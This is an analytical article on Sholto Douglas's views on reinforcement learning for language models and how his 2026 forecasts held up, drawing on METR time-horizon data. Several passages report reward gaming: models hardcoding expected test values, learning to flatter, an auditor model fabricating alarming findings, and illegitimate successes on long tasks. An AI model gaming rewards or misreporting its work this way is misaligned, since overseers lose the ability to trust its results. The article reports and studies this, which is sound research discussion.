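# Sholto Douglas on reinforcement learning and short AI timelines: his claims and how they have held up

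## Who is Sholto Douglas, and where does he state his views?

Sholto Douglas is an artificial intelligence researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. He works on reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. He previously worked at Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. In long interviews and in posts on X (formerly Twitter), he argues that reinforcement learning will keep making language models better, and that AI will soon do much of the work of software engineers, office staff and AI researchers. Many people at AI companies expect something similar. Outsiders can check Douglas's predictions because he publicly gave dates for them and asked his interviewer to hold him to them.

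### Career

Douglas gave the fullest account of his path in an interview that the investor Joe Lonsdale recorded with him in August 2026. Huxiu's *2万亿美元估值靠什么撑？* (2026) contains a Chinese translation. Douglas grew up in Sydney and finished a degree in robotics in 2019. Around 2020, after reading many papers and blog posts, he became convinced that scaling worked, meaning that models improve with more data and computing power. He also concluded that the field was on course to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across all intellectual work, within the decade. While working an ordinary day job, he did research at night and on weekends, hoping to show that he could meet the standard of a place like DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

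Douglas told Lonsdale that he had spent two years at DeepMind and the last eighteen months at Anthropic, which puts the move at about February 2025. Global Advisors, a consultancy, writes in a profile that he joined Google just before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped design cheaper infrastructure for inference, the running of a trained model to answer its users. The profile is a secondary source, but its dates fit his account. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think* (2024), the host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that Douglas spent most days at Google writing code side by side with Sergey Brin, the company's co-founder. Douglas corrected him, saying that it was not every day and only on particular projects that interested Brin.

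In May 2025, Patel described Douglas's job at Anthropic as "scaling RL". Lonsdale introduced him as a technical lead for reinforcement learning, and the podcast No Priors listed him in December 2025 as a member of the technical staff. He is a senior researcher, not an executive, and he is discussing his own area of work.

### Pre-training, reinforcement learning and time horizon

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, with random values. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) at every point in a huge collection of text. It assigns a probability to each token in a vocabulary of, say, 50,000, the figure that Trenton Bricken, Douglas's colleague at Anthropic, used in Patel's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model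 gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1% gives a penalty of about 4.6, 50% gives about 0.7, and 100% gives zero. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. Since every token has a known right answer, the model gets some correction everywhere, even in passages that it predicts badly. Bricken called this a very dense reward. The result is a base model, which has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning but only continues text.

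Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards and provides much sparser feedback. The model gets a score only after a whole attempt at a task, which is perhaps thousands of tokens long. Suppose it tries a programming problem eight times and two attempts pass the tests. A common method subtracts the average score, here 0.25, from each score, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training then makes the tokens of the passing attempts more probable and those of the failing attempts less probable. If all eight fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing, which is one reason to start from a base model that already succeeds sometimes. The score can come from people who pick the better of two answers (RL from human feedback), but Douglas told Patel that people judge badly here and tend, for example, to favour longer answers. In RL from verifiable rewards, the score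 comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a maths answer with the known one or running a software test. Models can cheat these checks too. Douglas described models finding the hidden test in stored files and writing the expected value straight into their code.

The two stages can advance separately. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, so about eighteen months of improvement came from the later training alone.

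Most of the dated forecasts depend on the idea of a time horizon. In May 2025 Douglas said that models had progressed much further in the intellectual difficulty of the tasks they could handle than in the length of time over which those tasks run. The evaluation group METR defines time horizon exactly, as the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. To find it, the evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same set, fit a curve of success rate against task length, and read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon may need only ten minutes for a task that takes a skilled person four hours, but it fails half of such tasks, so people can't rely on it for them. Douglas usually speaks more loosely. When he told Lonsdale that he could now leave a model alone with a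 day or even two days of work, he gave no success rate, so his figure is not directly comparable with a measured one.

### Posts and interviews

Douglas posts on X as @_sholtodouglas, sometimes to defend Anthropic, and his posts reach well beyond his followers. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the All-In podcast that, according to people he trusted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Fortune (2026) reported that Baker took this as proof of a "maximalist" vision, and that the investor David Sacks called it "hubristic". Douglas replied on X that the claim was "completely false". Benzinga's *CEO Dario Amodei Pushes Back on Criticism From Critics* reports that Baker thanked him for setting the record straight and said that his broader worry was how Amodei talks in public about risk and regulation.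 The podcast This Week In AI linked to Douglas's reply in its show notes.

That exchange illustrates the value and limits of a post as evidence. Douglas works at the company and may well know how Amodei talks there, but he can hardly know everything Amodei has said in private. Readers can't tell from the words "completely false" what he based his denial on. Baker's sources were anonymous, so the denial was arguably better evidence, but neither side offered anything a third person could check.

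The interviews are where he gives reasons. The main ones, in order:

| Date | Programme and host | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2024 | Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel (with Bricken) | How language models are trained and how they work inside |
| 25 March 2025 | Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel (with Bricken) | Listeners' questions, including careers in view of AGI |
| 22 May 2025 | Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel (with Bricken) | How far RL can scale, and the path to autonomous agents |
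| 19 December 2025 | No Priors, Sarah Guo and Elad Gil | A short prediction for 2026 |
| 5 February 2026 | TBPN, a technology talk show | The release of Claude Opus 4.6, and AI for office work |
| 2 October 2026 | Joe Lonsdale's podcast (with Nicholas Marwell) | AGI, its risks, regulation and open-source models |

These appearances differ a lot in how much weight they deserve. The May 2025 conversation lasts two hours and 24 minutes. The No Priors appearance is a single prediction in a forty-minute episode that also collects forecasts from fourteen other guests. The TBPN interview came just after an Anthropic product launch, when a researcher at the company has reason to be upbeat. TBPN Digest indexes it under the phrase "software-only singularity". Marwell, the other guest on Lonsdale's programme, helps lead the science of reinforcement learning at Anthropic and had been there for three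 years.

At the end of the 2025 episode, Patel promised a third the following year, but the Dwarkesh Podcast feed up to 13 November 2026 has no new episode with Douglas and Bricken. Another would be useful because Patel can ask Douglas about his earlier answers. In 2025 he reminded Douglas of his claim, a year before, that AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) were held back by a lack of "extra nines" of reliability, such as the step from 99% to 99.9%. Douglas said this had probably been the wrong diagnosis, and that he now thought models struggled more with missing context and with loosely defined jobs that take a lot of exploring.

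A reader who knew only the posts would miss that kind of correction, along with the deadlines. In his best-known forecast about software agents, Douglas gave a window, from the end of 2025 to May 2026, and described the work they would do as close to a day of a junior engineer's work, or a couple of hours of competent, independent work. Without those details, the forecast would be only a claim that AI will soon be good at programming, which nobody could prove wrong. The posts are more useful for dating a change of mind or seeing what he chooses to dispute in public.

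### An inside witness

Douglas sees results before the public does, and some that the public never sees. This should make his forecasts better than an outsider's, but it also makes them harder to check. In the May 2025 interview, Patel asked whether laboratories would have to build a special training environment for every skill. Douglas described the trade-off between paying people to break a task into steps and paying for more computing power, but said, "I can't really talk about where exactly people sit". Listeners therefore don't get the numbers that would settle the question. When he sounds confident about something a year away, outsiders can't tell whether he has seen it partly work in the laboratory or is extrapolating like everyone else.

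His employer needs people to believe in fast progress. Between the recording of Lonsdale's interview and its release, Anthropic made public its filing for a stock market listing. The introduction to the translation on Huxiu gives the main figures: revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, an operating loss of more than $8 billion, and at least $518 billion in long-term commitments for cloud services, computing power and infrastructure, ahead of a listing that might value the company at over $2 trillion. Such commitments make sense only if the models keep improving and customers keep paying for the improvement, so a forecast that AI will soon do most office work also implies that Anthropic can pay its bills. This doesn't make Douglas insincere. He says he was convinced about scaling in 2020, well before he worked for a company that profited from it, and people with his beliefs are the ones who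 apply to such companies. But this self-selection also makes the laboratory a poor place for him to hear the case against those beliefs.

Some critics discount the warnings as well as the promises. In Fortune's account, Sacks accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Lonsdale, an Anthropic investor, holds a similar view. On 25 September, a week before the interview with Douglas and Marwell came out, *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy* (Brock, 2026) reported his attack on the leading firms' talk of existential risk. If the critics are right, even a gloomy statement from an Anthropic employee can serve the company. The most trustworthy remarks would then be those that serve nobody, such as Douglas's admission in 2025 that agents were worse than he had expected at computer use, meaning operating ordinary software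 through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

Lonsdale has also alleged that Anthropic's communications staff objected to the release of parts of the interview. Neither the company nor the two guests appear to have responded in public, so the only account comes from Lonsdale, who has a known quarrel with the industry's messaging. The allegation is plausible, since Anthropic's communications staff do see some of what its employees write before it is published. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, says that he showed them his essay beforehand and that he speaks only for himself. The gap of more than a month between recording and release is consistent with a dispute over cuts, but equally with ordinary caution, because American securities law restricts what a company may say in public while it prepares to sell shares.

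Whether or not anything was cut, the published interview still covers uncomfortable subjects. The guests discuss unemployment, biological weapons risk and cyberattacks, and Douglas rules out any slowdown in which the United States stops and China carries on. InfoQ, the technology publication that made the Chinese translation on Huxiu, also shortened the interview, so a passage missing from that text doesn't show that Anthropic wanted it removed.

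## Why does he expect reinforcement learning to keep improving language models?

When Patel asked in May 2025 what had changed in a year, Douglas answered that RL on language models had "finally worked". He meant that researchers now had an algorithm that could make a model perform as well and as reliably as a human expert, given a good feedback loop, in which the model can attempt the task repeatedly and reliably find out whether it succeeded. He thought the evidence was conclusive only for competitive programming and mathematics. His forecasts therefore also depend on the method carrying over to other work, and he made parts of that argument at different points in the interview.

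### The argument of May 2025

Douglas treats the difficulty of a task and its length as separate challenges, and thought models had made much more progress on difficulty. If the two are separate, an agent that loses track of what it is doing during an afternoon's work hasn't reached an intellectual limit and may just need practice on longer tasks.

Douglas thinks that reinforcement learning can take a model past human level if the reward is clean enough. His evidence is DeepMind's programs for Go and chess, which passed human level on reward alone. He sees nothing in the structure of the algorithm that stops it from putting new knowledge into a network, given enough computing power (compute) and the right method. In his view, how soon AI masters a kind of work then depends largely on how well a machine can check it. Software came early because a machine can check whether code compiles and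 passes its tests. He expects AI to help win a Nobel Prize before it writes a novel worthy of a Pulitzer, because scientific work has more layers that someone can verify.

A model's answers can be checked even when a question has no single right answer. Douglas cited an OpenAI study in which doctors wrote marking criteria for medical questions, such as whether an answer mentioned a certain point, and language models could mark the answers well enough. His rule of thumb is that a model can probably apply any criteria that a person without special training could apply. He was much less sure about models' ability to judge work when that takes expertise or taste. This limits the argument quite a bit, because a lot of office work succeeds only if a reader likes it.

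Patel then raised an objection from two earlier guests, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who expect slower progress. AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, could also explore and became very strong, yet it wasn't an early form of general AI, so they saw no reason to expect more from language models. Douglas replied that a two-player game in which both sides see the whole board is an extremely friendly setting for RL. One player always wins, so even a game between two beginners yields a reward. But a system that starts from nothing and tries to repair a program will fail every time and learn nothing. Outside games, AlphaZero therefore never had "the first rung", which pre-training gives language models. Douglas said that in RL papers from around 2017, the learning curves stay flat for a long time while the system works out the basic mechanics of its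 world and then rise sharply, whereas the curves for language models rise from the start.

Finally, Douglas expects the skills that models learn through RL, which look patchy now, to generalise as laboratories train on more kinds of task, as the skills of earlier language models did. In the days of GPT-2, people adapted small models to particular jobs and found them much better at those jobs than at anything else. GPT-4, trained on far more text and a much wider variety of it, beat the specialised models at their own tasks. His example of RL skills generalising was a version of Claude that Bricken had given tools for inspecting another model's internals. It found a bad behaviour that colleagues had deliberately planted in that model, although nobody had used RL to train it to do this. Bricken was more cautious, and said that habits learned in RL, such as backing out of a failed approach,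 weren't yet generalising "incredibly well".

This is the weakest step in the argument, because the internet supplied the variety in GPT-4's training with almost no extra effort, whereas people have to create it for RL.

### Why the first successes matter

Suppose a model attempts a problem 64 times, with the same chance p of success each time. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^64. If p is 0.1%, that chance is 6%, so the model earns no reward in 94 batches out of 100. If p is 5%, the chance rises to 96%.

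A small improvement in the base model can make that difference. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about 0.1% of the time, while one that gets each step right 74% of the time completes it about 5% of the time. So better pre-training can make RL work well on a task where it would otherwise achieve nothing, and the effect is stronger for longer tasks.

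What happens to the successes depends on the algorithm. Anthropic hasn't published its own. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published a widely used one in its DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. It subtracts the group's average score, as in the earlier example with eight attempts, and then divides by the standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 3 of the 64 attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the mean reward is 3/64, or about 0.047, and the standard deviation is about 0.21. Each success then has an advantage of about +4.5 and each failure about −0.22. Training makes the tokens of the three successes much more probable and those of the 61 failures slightly less probable. If 32 attempts had succeeded, the advantages would have been +1 and −1, so this rule reinforces rare successes most strongly. The model again learns nothing if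 all 64 attempts fail, or if all 64 succeed.

Useful problems are therefore ones the model solves some of the time, and they have to get harder as the model improves. Douglas made the same point about benchmarks. He said researchers worked for years on Hendrycks MATH, a set of mathematics problems, because its five levels of difficulty let them see steady progress. FrontierMath, a much harder set, made sense only once models could solve nearly all of the easier one.

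### Does RL teach anything new?

In 2025 Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared base models with RL-trained versions of the same models. The RL-trained versions did better on a single try, but the base models caught up when given enough tries per question. Patel asked Douglas whether RL was creating abilities or only narrowing the focus of a model that already had them.

This result can occur if RL concentrates the model on approaches that usually work and drops some of the others. Suppose RL raises the success rate on one problem from 5% to 60%, but lowers it from 1% to zero on another that needs an unusual approach. With one try per problem, the trained model does far better on average. With 256 tries, the base model will almost certainly solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, which the trained model never solves.

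Douglas replied that the study used Llama and Qwen models and, he believed, far less compute for RL than had gone into the base models, though he admitted he didn't know how much the researchers had used. He treats training compute as a decent proxy for how much new knowledge a model gains, so a small amount of RL should mostly sharpen what the model already knows. His other evidence, the Go and chess programs, shows that RL can create knowledge in principle, but those programs played enormous numbers of games whose results could be scored perfectly. Whether RL also creates knowledge in language models is an empirical question.

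Bricken's answer may be better. He said real work involves so many possible actions that most of what people want from a model is to narrow them to the sensible ones. A model that produces the right answer once in 256 tries is no use to a user who can't tell which answer is right.

The most striking later evidence comes from mathematics. Huxiu reports from the Lonsdale interview that models went from 0% to over 60% on one mathematics evaluation within a year. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks,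 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed it with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

No one had the answer beforehand, so the model can't have been recalling it, and luck over a few hundred tries doesn't produce an argument of that length. This fits Douglas's claim that ability has no obvious ceiling at the human level in work a machine can verify. But the proof doesn't show how much RL contributed, because Claude's base model and the compute used in the search also played a part. So did Alpöge, who guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Separating these contributions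 would require a comparison with less RL and everything else unchanged.

### How much compute does each improvement take?

Even if RL can teach models new things, it may be very expensive. In May 2025 the cost hardly mattered. Patel recalled Amodei writing that companies were spending only about a million dollars on RL, against hundreds of millions on a base model, and asked why they didn't spend more. Douglas answered that it was better to get the algorithm right first. He compared the decision to choosing when to launch a spaceship, since a ship that leaves later overtakes one that left earlier if engines are improving quickly. He also noted that OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for its reasoning model o3 as for o1, and said that everyone else was scaling up too.

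Five months later, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worked out how much such increases improve performance. He used OpenAI's published charts of model scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The charts show how scores change with more RL and with more inference compute, which lets the finished model think for longer.

| What OpenAI increased | Increase | AIME score | Gain per tenfold increase |
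|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute, o1 | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 30 points |
| RL compute, o1 | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 16.5 points |
| RL compute, o1 through o3 | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 15.5 points |

The last row comes from a different version of the test. A tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Matching a k-fold rise in inference therefore takes about k² times the RL, so matching a 100-fold rise takes a 10,000-fold increase. Ord checked this against later models. If o3 had ten times the RL of o1, the extra RL should help about as much as tripling inference compute, and OpenAI's charts show roughly that.

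The early increases in RL compute were cheap because they started from almost nothing. In Ord's illustrative figures, going from o1 to o3 raised the total cost of training from 1.01 times that of the base model to 1.1 times. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, which xAI suggested it had reached with Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a million times more RL compute, which nobody could afford. He concluded that cheap scaling of RL was nearly over and that most further gains would come from longer thinking, which companies have to pay for every time someone uses the model.

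Douglas had already accepted part of this. In May he said that laboratories could raise training compute dramatically for only a couple more years, and he recalled a conversation with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that became a section called "this decade or bust" in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He and Ord agree that this rapid growth in compute is temporary, but they disagree about how much it will improve the models. Douglas's spaceship analogy suggests that they disagree because he expects training methods to improve, while Ord's calculation holds them fixed.

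There are other reasons to doubt the larger numbers. Ord compares ways of reaching the same score, but RL may also raise the best score a model can reach with any amount of thinking, in which case more inference couldn't replace it. The poor slope may also have a cause that engineers can work on. DeepSeek's R1 model gave steadily longer answers as its training went on. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number. Using 100 times the compute would then allow only ten times as many steps, which alone would halve the slope.

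The million-fold figure is even less reliable. It combines Ord's ratio of two with a separate estimate that 100 times more training is worth 1,000 times more inference. A ratio of 1.5 would reduce the figure from a million to about 32,000. That would still be far too expensive, but the drop shows how much the figure depends on a rough reading of a few charts.

Researchers have since measured such curves directly. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate, R, at RL compute C:

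R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, M the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. With a start of 20%, a ceiling of 80% and B = 1, the model scores 50% at M. Ten times more compute brings it to about 75%, and another tenfold increase brings it to just over 79%. With their training method, ScaleRL, a curve fitted to the early part of a run closely matched the final result. They also found that some methods that look better at small scale are worse at large scale.

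This partly supports Douglas's expectation. A laboratory can test methods with little compute and then use far more on the best one, which is the strategy behind his spaceship analogy. But any one run on a given set of tasks has a ceiling, and near it more compute brings almost no improvement. To make further progress, the laboratory needs better methods, better base models or new tasks.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the plateau usually lies far beyond the compute most researchers can afford, and that a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits the results well enough until then. That line and a curve with a plateau both fitted the data closely. The researchers' extrapolations held up to twice the compute in mathematics but were less reliable in coding and planning. That is a limited test, because the dispute is about 10,000-fold increases in compute.

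The companies probably know more than outsiders do. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* calls their interest in predicting such curves a poorly kept secret, and Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, RL Scaling Science* describes a team that studies how RL behaves as model size, compute and task length grow. Douglas may well have seen curves that answer Ord. Outsiders have to judge by results, which have been better than Ord's starker remarks implied. SemiAnalysis credited the major gains of late 2025 to more RL compute, and the Riemann proof came thirteen months after Ord wrote that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. Ord's narrower point, that progress will rely on expensive thinking at the time of use, could still be right, since outsiders can't tell from the proof how much came from better training and how much from longer thinking.

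### An environment for every skill

Patel himself objected that laboratories seem to need a new environment, meaning a simulated workplace with tasks and a way of scoring them, for each skill they teach a model, whereas people learn by doing the job. If models need a separate environment for every skill, he suggested, then a decade of slow, laborious work lies ahead, and that need is itself a sign that models lack some general ability to learn.

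Douglas called it a question of efficiency: a laboratory that doesn't pay people to break a task into steps can reward only the end result and pay for the compute that blind trial and error uses up. At the time companies were spending much more on chips than on human trainers. Bricken added that people need more teaching than they remember, and that someone opening Photoshop for the first time would go and watch a demonstration. Douglas did concede that nobody had evidence of models learning from as few examples as people do. (Whether they can keep learning after release, known as continual learning, bears on his forecasts for 2026.)

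Patel asked whether a model would be able to do his taxes by the end of 2026. Douglas answered, "if someone cares about it", meaning if someone at a laboratory used some RL to train it on the tax code. Patel pointed out that this implied the model still couldn't do tasks it hadn't been trained to do. That is hard to reconcile with the prediction that broad RL will soon generalise as GPT-4 did.

Spending since then suggests that the environments still matter. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe them as central to how the leading laboratories train models, and cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. This spending can make business sense even if Patel is right about learning, because a company pays once to teach a skill and every copy of the model then has it. But progress then depends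 on a supply of good tasks. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* argues that better environments are unlikely to push progress above the existing trend, though Douglas's case only requires the trend to continue.

An Anthropic experiment gives some support to both Douglas and Patel. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained the small model Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover behaviours the researchers had planted in them, much like the job in Douglas's example. After training, Haiku matched the much larger Opus 4.6, and the skill carried over to harder cases in a different software set-up. So the training generalised, though only to neighbouring tasks. Training in a purpose-built environment also made up for a large difference in general ability, roughly as Patel would expect.

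### When the model games the reward

All of this assumes that the reward measures what people want, and Douglas has described cases where it doesn't. He had brought up models that cheat on software tests, and he also gave Patel examples involving human feedback. OpenAI had found that rewarding a model for users' thumbs-up taught it to flatter. When Claude writes code that is 90% right, Douglas often closes the suggestion and finishes the job by hand, so a system that learned from his clicks would count a good answer as a failure.

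Patel asked why a model that fakes a test result would come to want to take over the world. Douglas replied that the model learns to get the reward, and faking the test is one way to do that. He expected training tasks to become much longer and broader within a year or two, perhaps as broad as making money on the internet. That goal suits RL because it is easy to score, but there are many harmful ways to achieve it. His forecasts depend on long tasks like this, where a bad reward could do the most damage.

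Rosu and Wang ran into the problem twice. They first rewarded their auditor for how concerning its findings were, and it learned to make up alarming ones. They then rewarded it for correctly identifying a planted behaviour, and it learned to state conclusions it hadn't established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model and rewarding the better one. They still had to include models with no planted behaviour, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms.

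## Which of his forecasts for 2026 came true?

Douglas's coding forecast came true, but most of the others were too vague to score or can't be checked on public evidence. He argues that models learn fastest where a machine can check the work. This implies that they would learn software before less well-defined office tasks, which is roughly what happened. He made the first six forecasts in the table to Patel in May 2025 and the last two on No Priors that December.

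| Forecast | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do close to a junior engineer's day of work, or a couple of hours of competent, independent work | End of 2025 to May 2026 | Met |
| A model applies three effects in a row in Photoshop | May 2026 | Probably met |
| Flight booking is "totally solved" | May 2026 | Partly met |
| A model reliably handles receipts and expense reports | End of 2026 | Not testable on public evidence |
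| A model reliably does a person's taxes, if a laboratory trains it to | End of 2026 | Not testable |
| Models point out where they are unsure | End of 2026 | Not testable as worded |
| Continual learning is "solved in a satisfying way" | End of 2026 | Not testable as worded |
| Robotics starts working much faster than people expect | 2026 | Not testable as worded |

### A junior engineer's day

Douglas's coding forecast had two targets joined by "or", and he gave no success rate for either. Bricken agreed with the forecast but said progress was uneven, since a model could already save him a whole day on routine website code.

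METR's time horizons are the best public yardstick. The figures below are for a 50% success rate, and the last one comes from a new, harder set of tasks.

| Date | Model | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best at the time | About 1 hour | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
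| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public model | 27 hours | |

The GPT-5 figure appears in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the Opus 4.6 figure in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

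Douglas's forecast of a couple of hours was safe. METR's long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months, would have taken models from one hour in March 2025 to two hours by that autumn, and GPT-5 reached two hours before his forecast window opened. His forecast of a full day was bolder. On the same trend, models would have reached eight hours between September and December 2026, at least four months too late for his forecast, but Opus 4.6 reached eight hours three months early.

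That figure is very uncertain, partly because only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take eight hours or longer. METR first reported 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and then corrected a mistake in the curve fitting, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of over eight hours to be illegitimate, which is the reward gaming that Douglas had described. METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the right correction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. Even a 60% cut would leave Opus 4.6 with a horizon of nearly five hours.

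In January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, but by March she thought this was much too conservative. The November figure is close to her January forecast, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

A bigger problem for someone who wants to hand over work is that the horizon assumes only 50% success. An agent that gets five tasks in a week, each as long as its horizon, will finish all five about 3% of the time, and somebody has to find out which ones failed. At 80% success, the horizon of Opus 4.5 was only 27 minutes, barely above GPT-5's 25. If the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons were the same for Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon would be a little over an hour. On the other hand, METR times skilled professionals, and a junior engineer would need longer for the same tasks.

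The tasks are also less messy than a real job. A METR researcher who co-wrote the original study points out that they are self-contained and that none involves interacting with a person. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can delegate, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways.

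Douglas's own experience fits the forecast. In the interview with Lonsdale, he said that eighteen months earlier he had been writing nearly all his code line by line. A few months after joining Anthropic, he was directing a model every few minutes, asking for the next function and checking for mistakes. By August 2026, as Huxiu translates him, he could hand over a day or two of work and see his project move forward, as if he had gained a junior team member. Several agents were working on reinforcement learning research while he talked. He is an expert with early access, judging his own prediction, so this is better evidence of what agents can do than of what an ordinary software team gets from them.

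Company-wide figures suggest that the agents still need a good deal of human attention. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Yet non-technical staff would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produced. Agents waiting for a person account for 80% of the delays in Claude sessions, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

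Models do worse on tests of real work than on METR's tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates of the length of tasks models can complete with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimated lengths were 33 times those of the tasks models managed at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Naam inferred the estimates from a general capability index, and that conversion may account for part of the discrepancy but is unlikely to explain all of it.

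Still, Douglas forecast that agents would be able to do close to a day of junior-level work, or a couple of hours of competent work, and the models of early 2026 could do that on well-defined software tasks. He did not promise that an employer could leave the agent unsupervised, and that forecast would have failed.

### What was holding agents back?

The half-the-time problem is relevant to Douglas's shift, between 2024 and 2025, from blaming poor reliability to blaming missing context and loosely defined work. Reliability matters because small error rates compound over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, an agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right finishes 90% of the time. In his later diagnosis, Douglas also mentioned complex changes across many files, and he said the whole problem came down to whether the user could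 give the agent a good feedback loop.

Bricken disagreed and said, "I still think that it's the nines of reliability." He thought the 2024 diagnosis had been right when people used models through a chat window and copied text back and forth. Since then, agents had gained tools for fetching their own context and storing facts. He said they could do much more with careful prompting than the average user assumed.

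METR's figures allow a rough test of whether agents' failures are spread evenly over working time. If an agent runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, at a rate λ, its chance of finishing a task of length t is e^(−λt). This equals 80% at t = 0.22/λ and 50% at t = 0.69/λ, so the 50% horizon should be about three times the 80% horizon. It was 5.5 times as long for GPT-5 and nearly eleven times as long for Opus 4.5, which suggests that failures are not spread evenly. Models fail at some short tasks and finish some very long ones, so the kind of task matters a lot, which favours Douglas's later view.

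This is only suggestive. METR calculates both horizons from a single fitted curve with two parameters, so they aren't independent measurements. Errors in the task lengths would also widen the gap between them.

The November update supports the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks have poor feedback loops. But Bricken's point matters more to customers, who can't hand over even a suitable task to an agent that fails at it too often.

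### Photoshop, flights and expenses

In May 2025, Douglas said AI agents' weakness at computer use was temporary. Patel asked whether, in a year, he could tell a model to open Photoshop and add three effects in sequence, including some that required selecting part of the photo. Douglas said, "Totally." When Patel inferred that flight booking would be "totally solved" too, Douglas agreed.

He reasoned that computer use doesn't differ fundamentally from software engineering. A model can take in a screen as tokens, locate objects in an image and reason about what it sees. The remaining difference was that laboratories found it slightly harder to build feedback loops for computer use. Patel thought the field might have much further to go. He recalled that Google researchers had trained a simple language model on two trillion tokens in 2007, many years before anything like ChatGPT, and suggested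 that the clumsy computer-use demonstrations of 2025 might be a similarly early step.

METR's work gives Patel some support. In a follow-up to its original study, METR found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. At that ratio, Opus 4.5's software time horizon of nearly five hours would correspond to between three and seven minutes of visual computer use. A practised person might need about that long to apply three Photoshop effects, so the model would succeed perhaps half the time.

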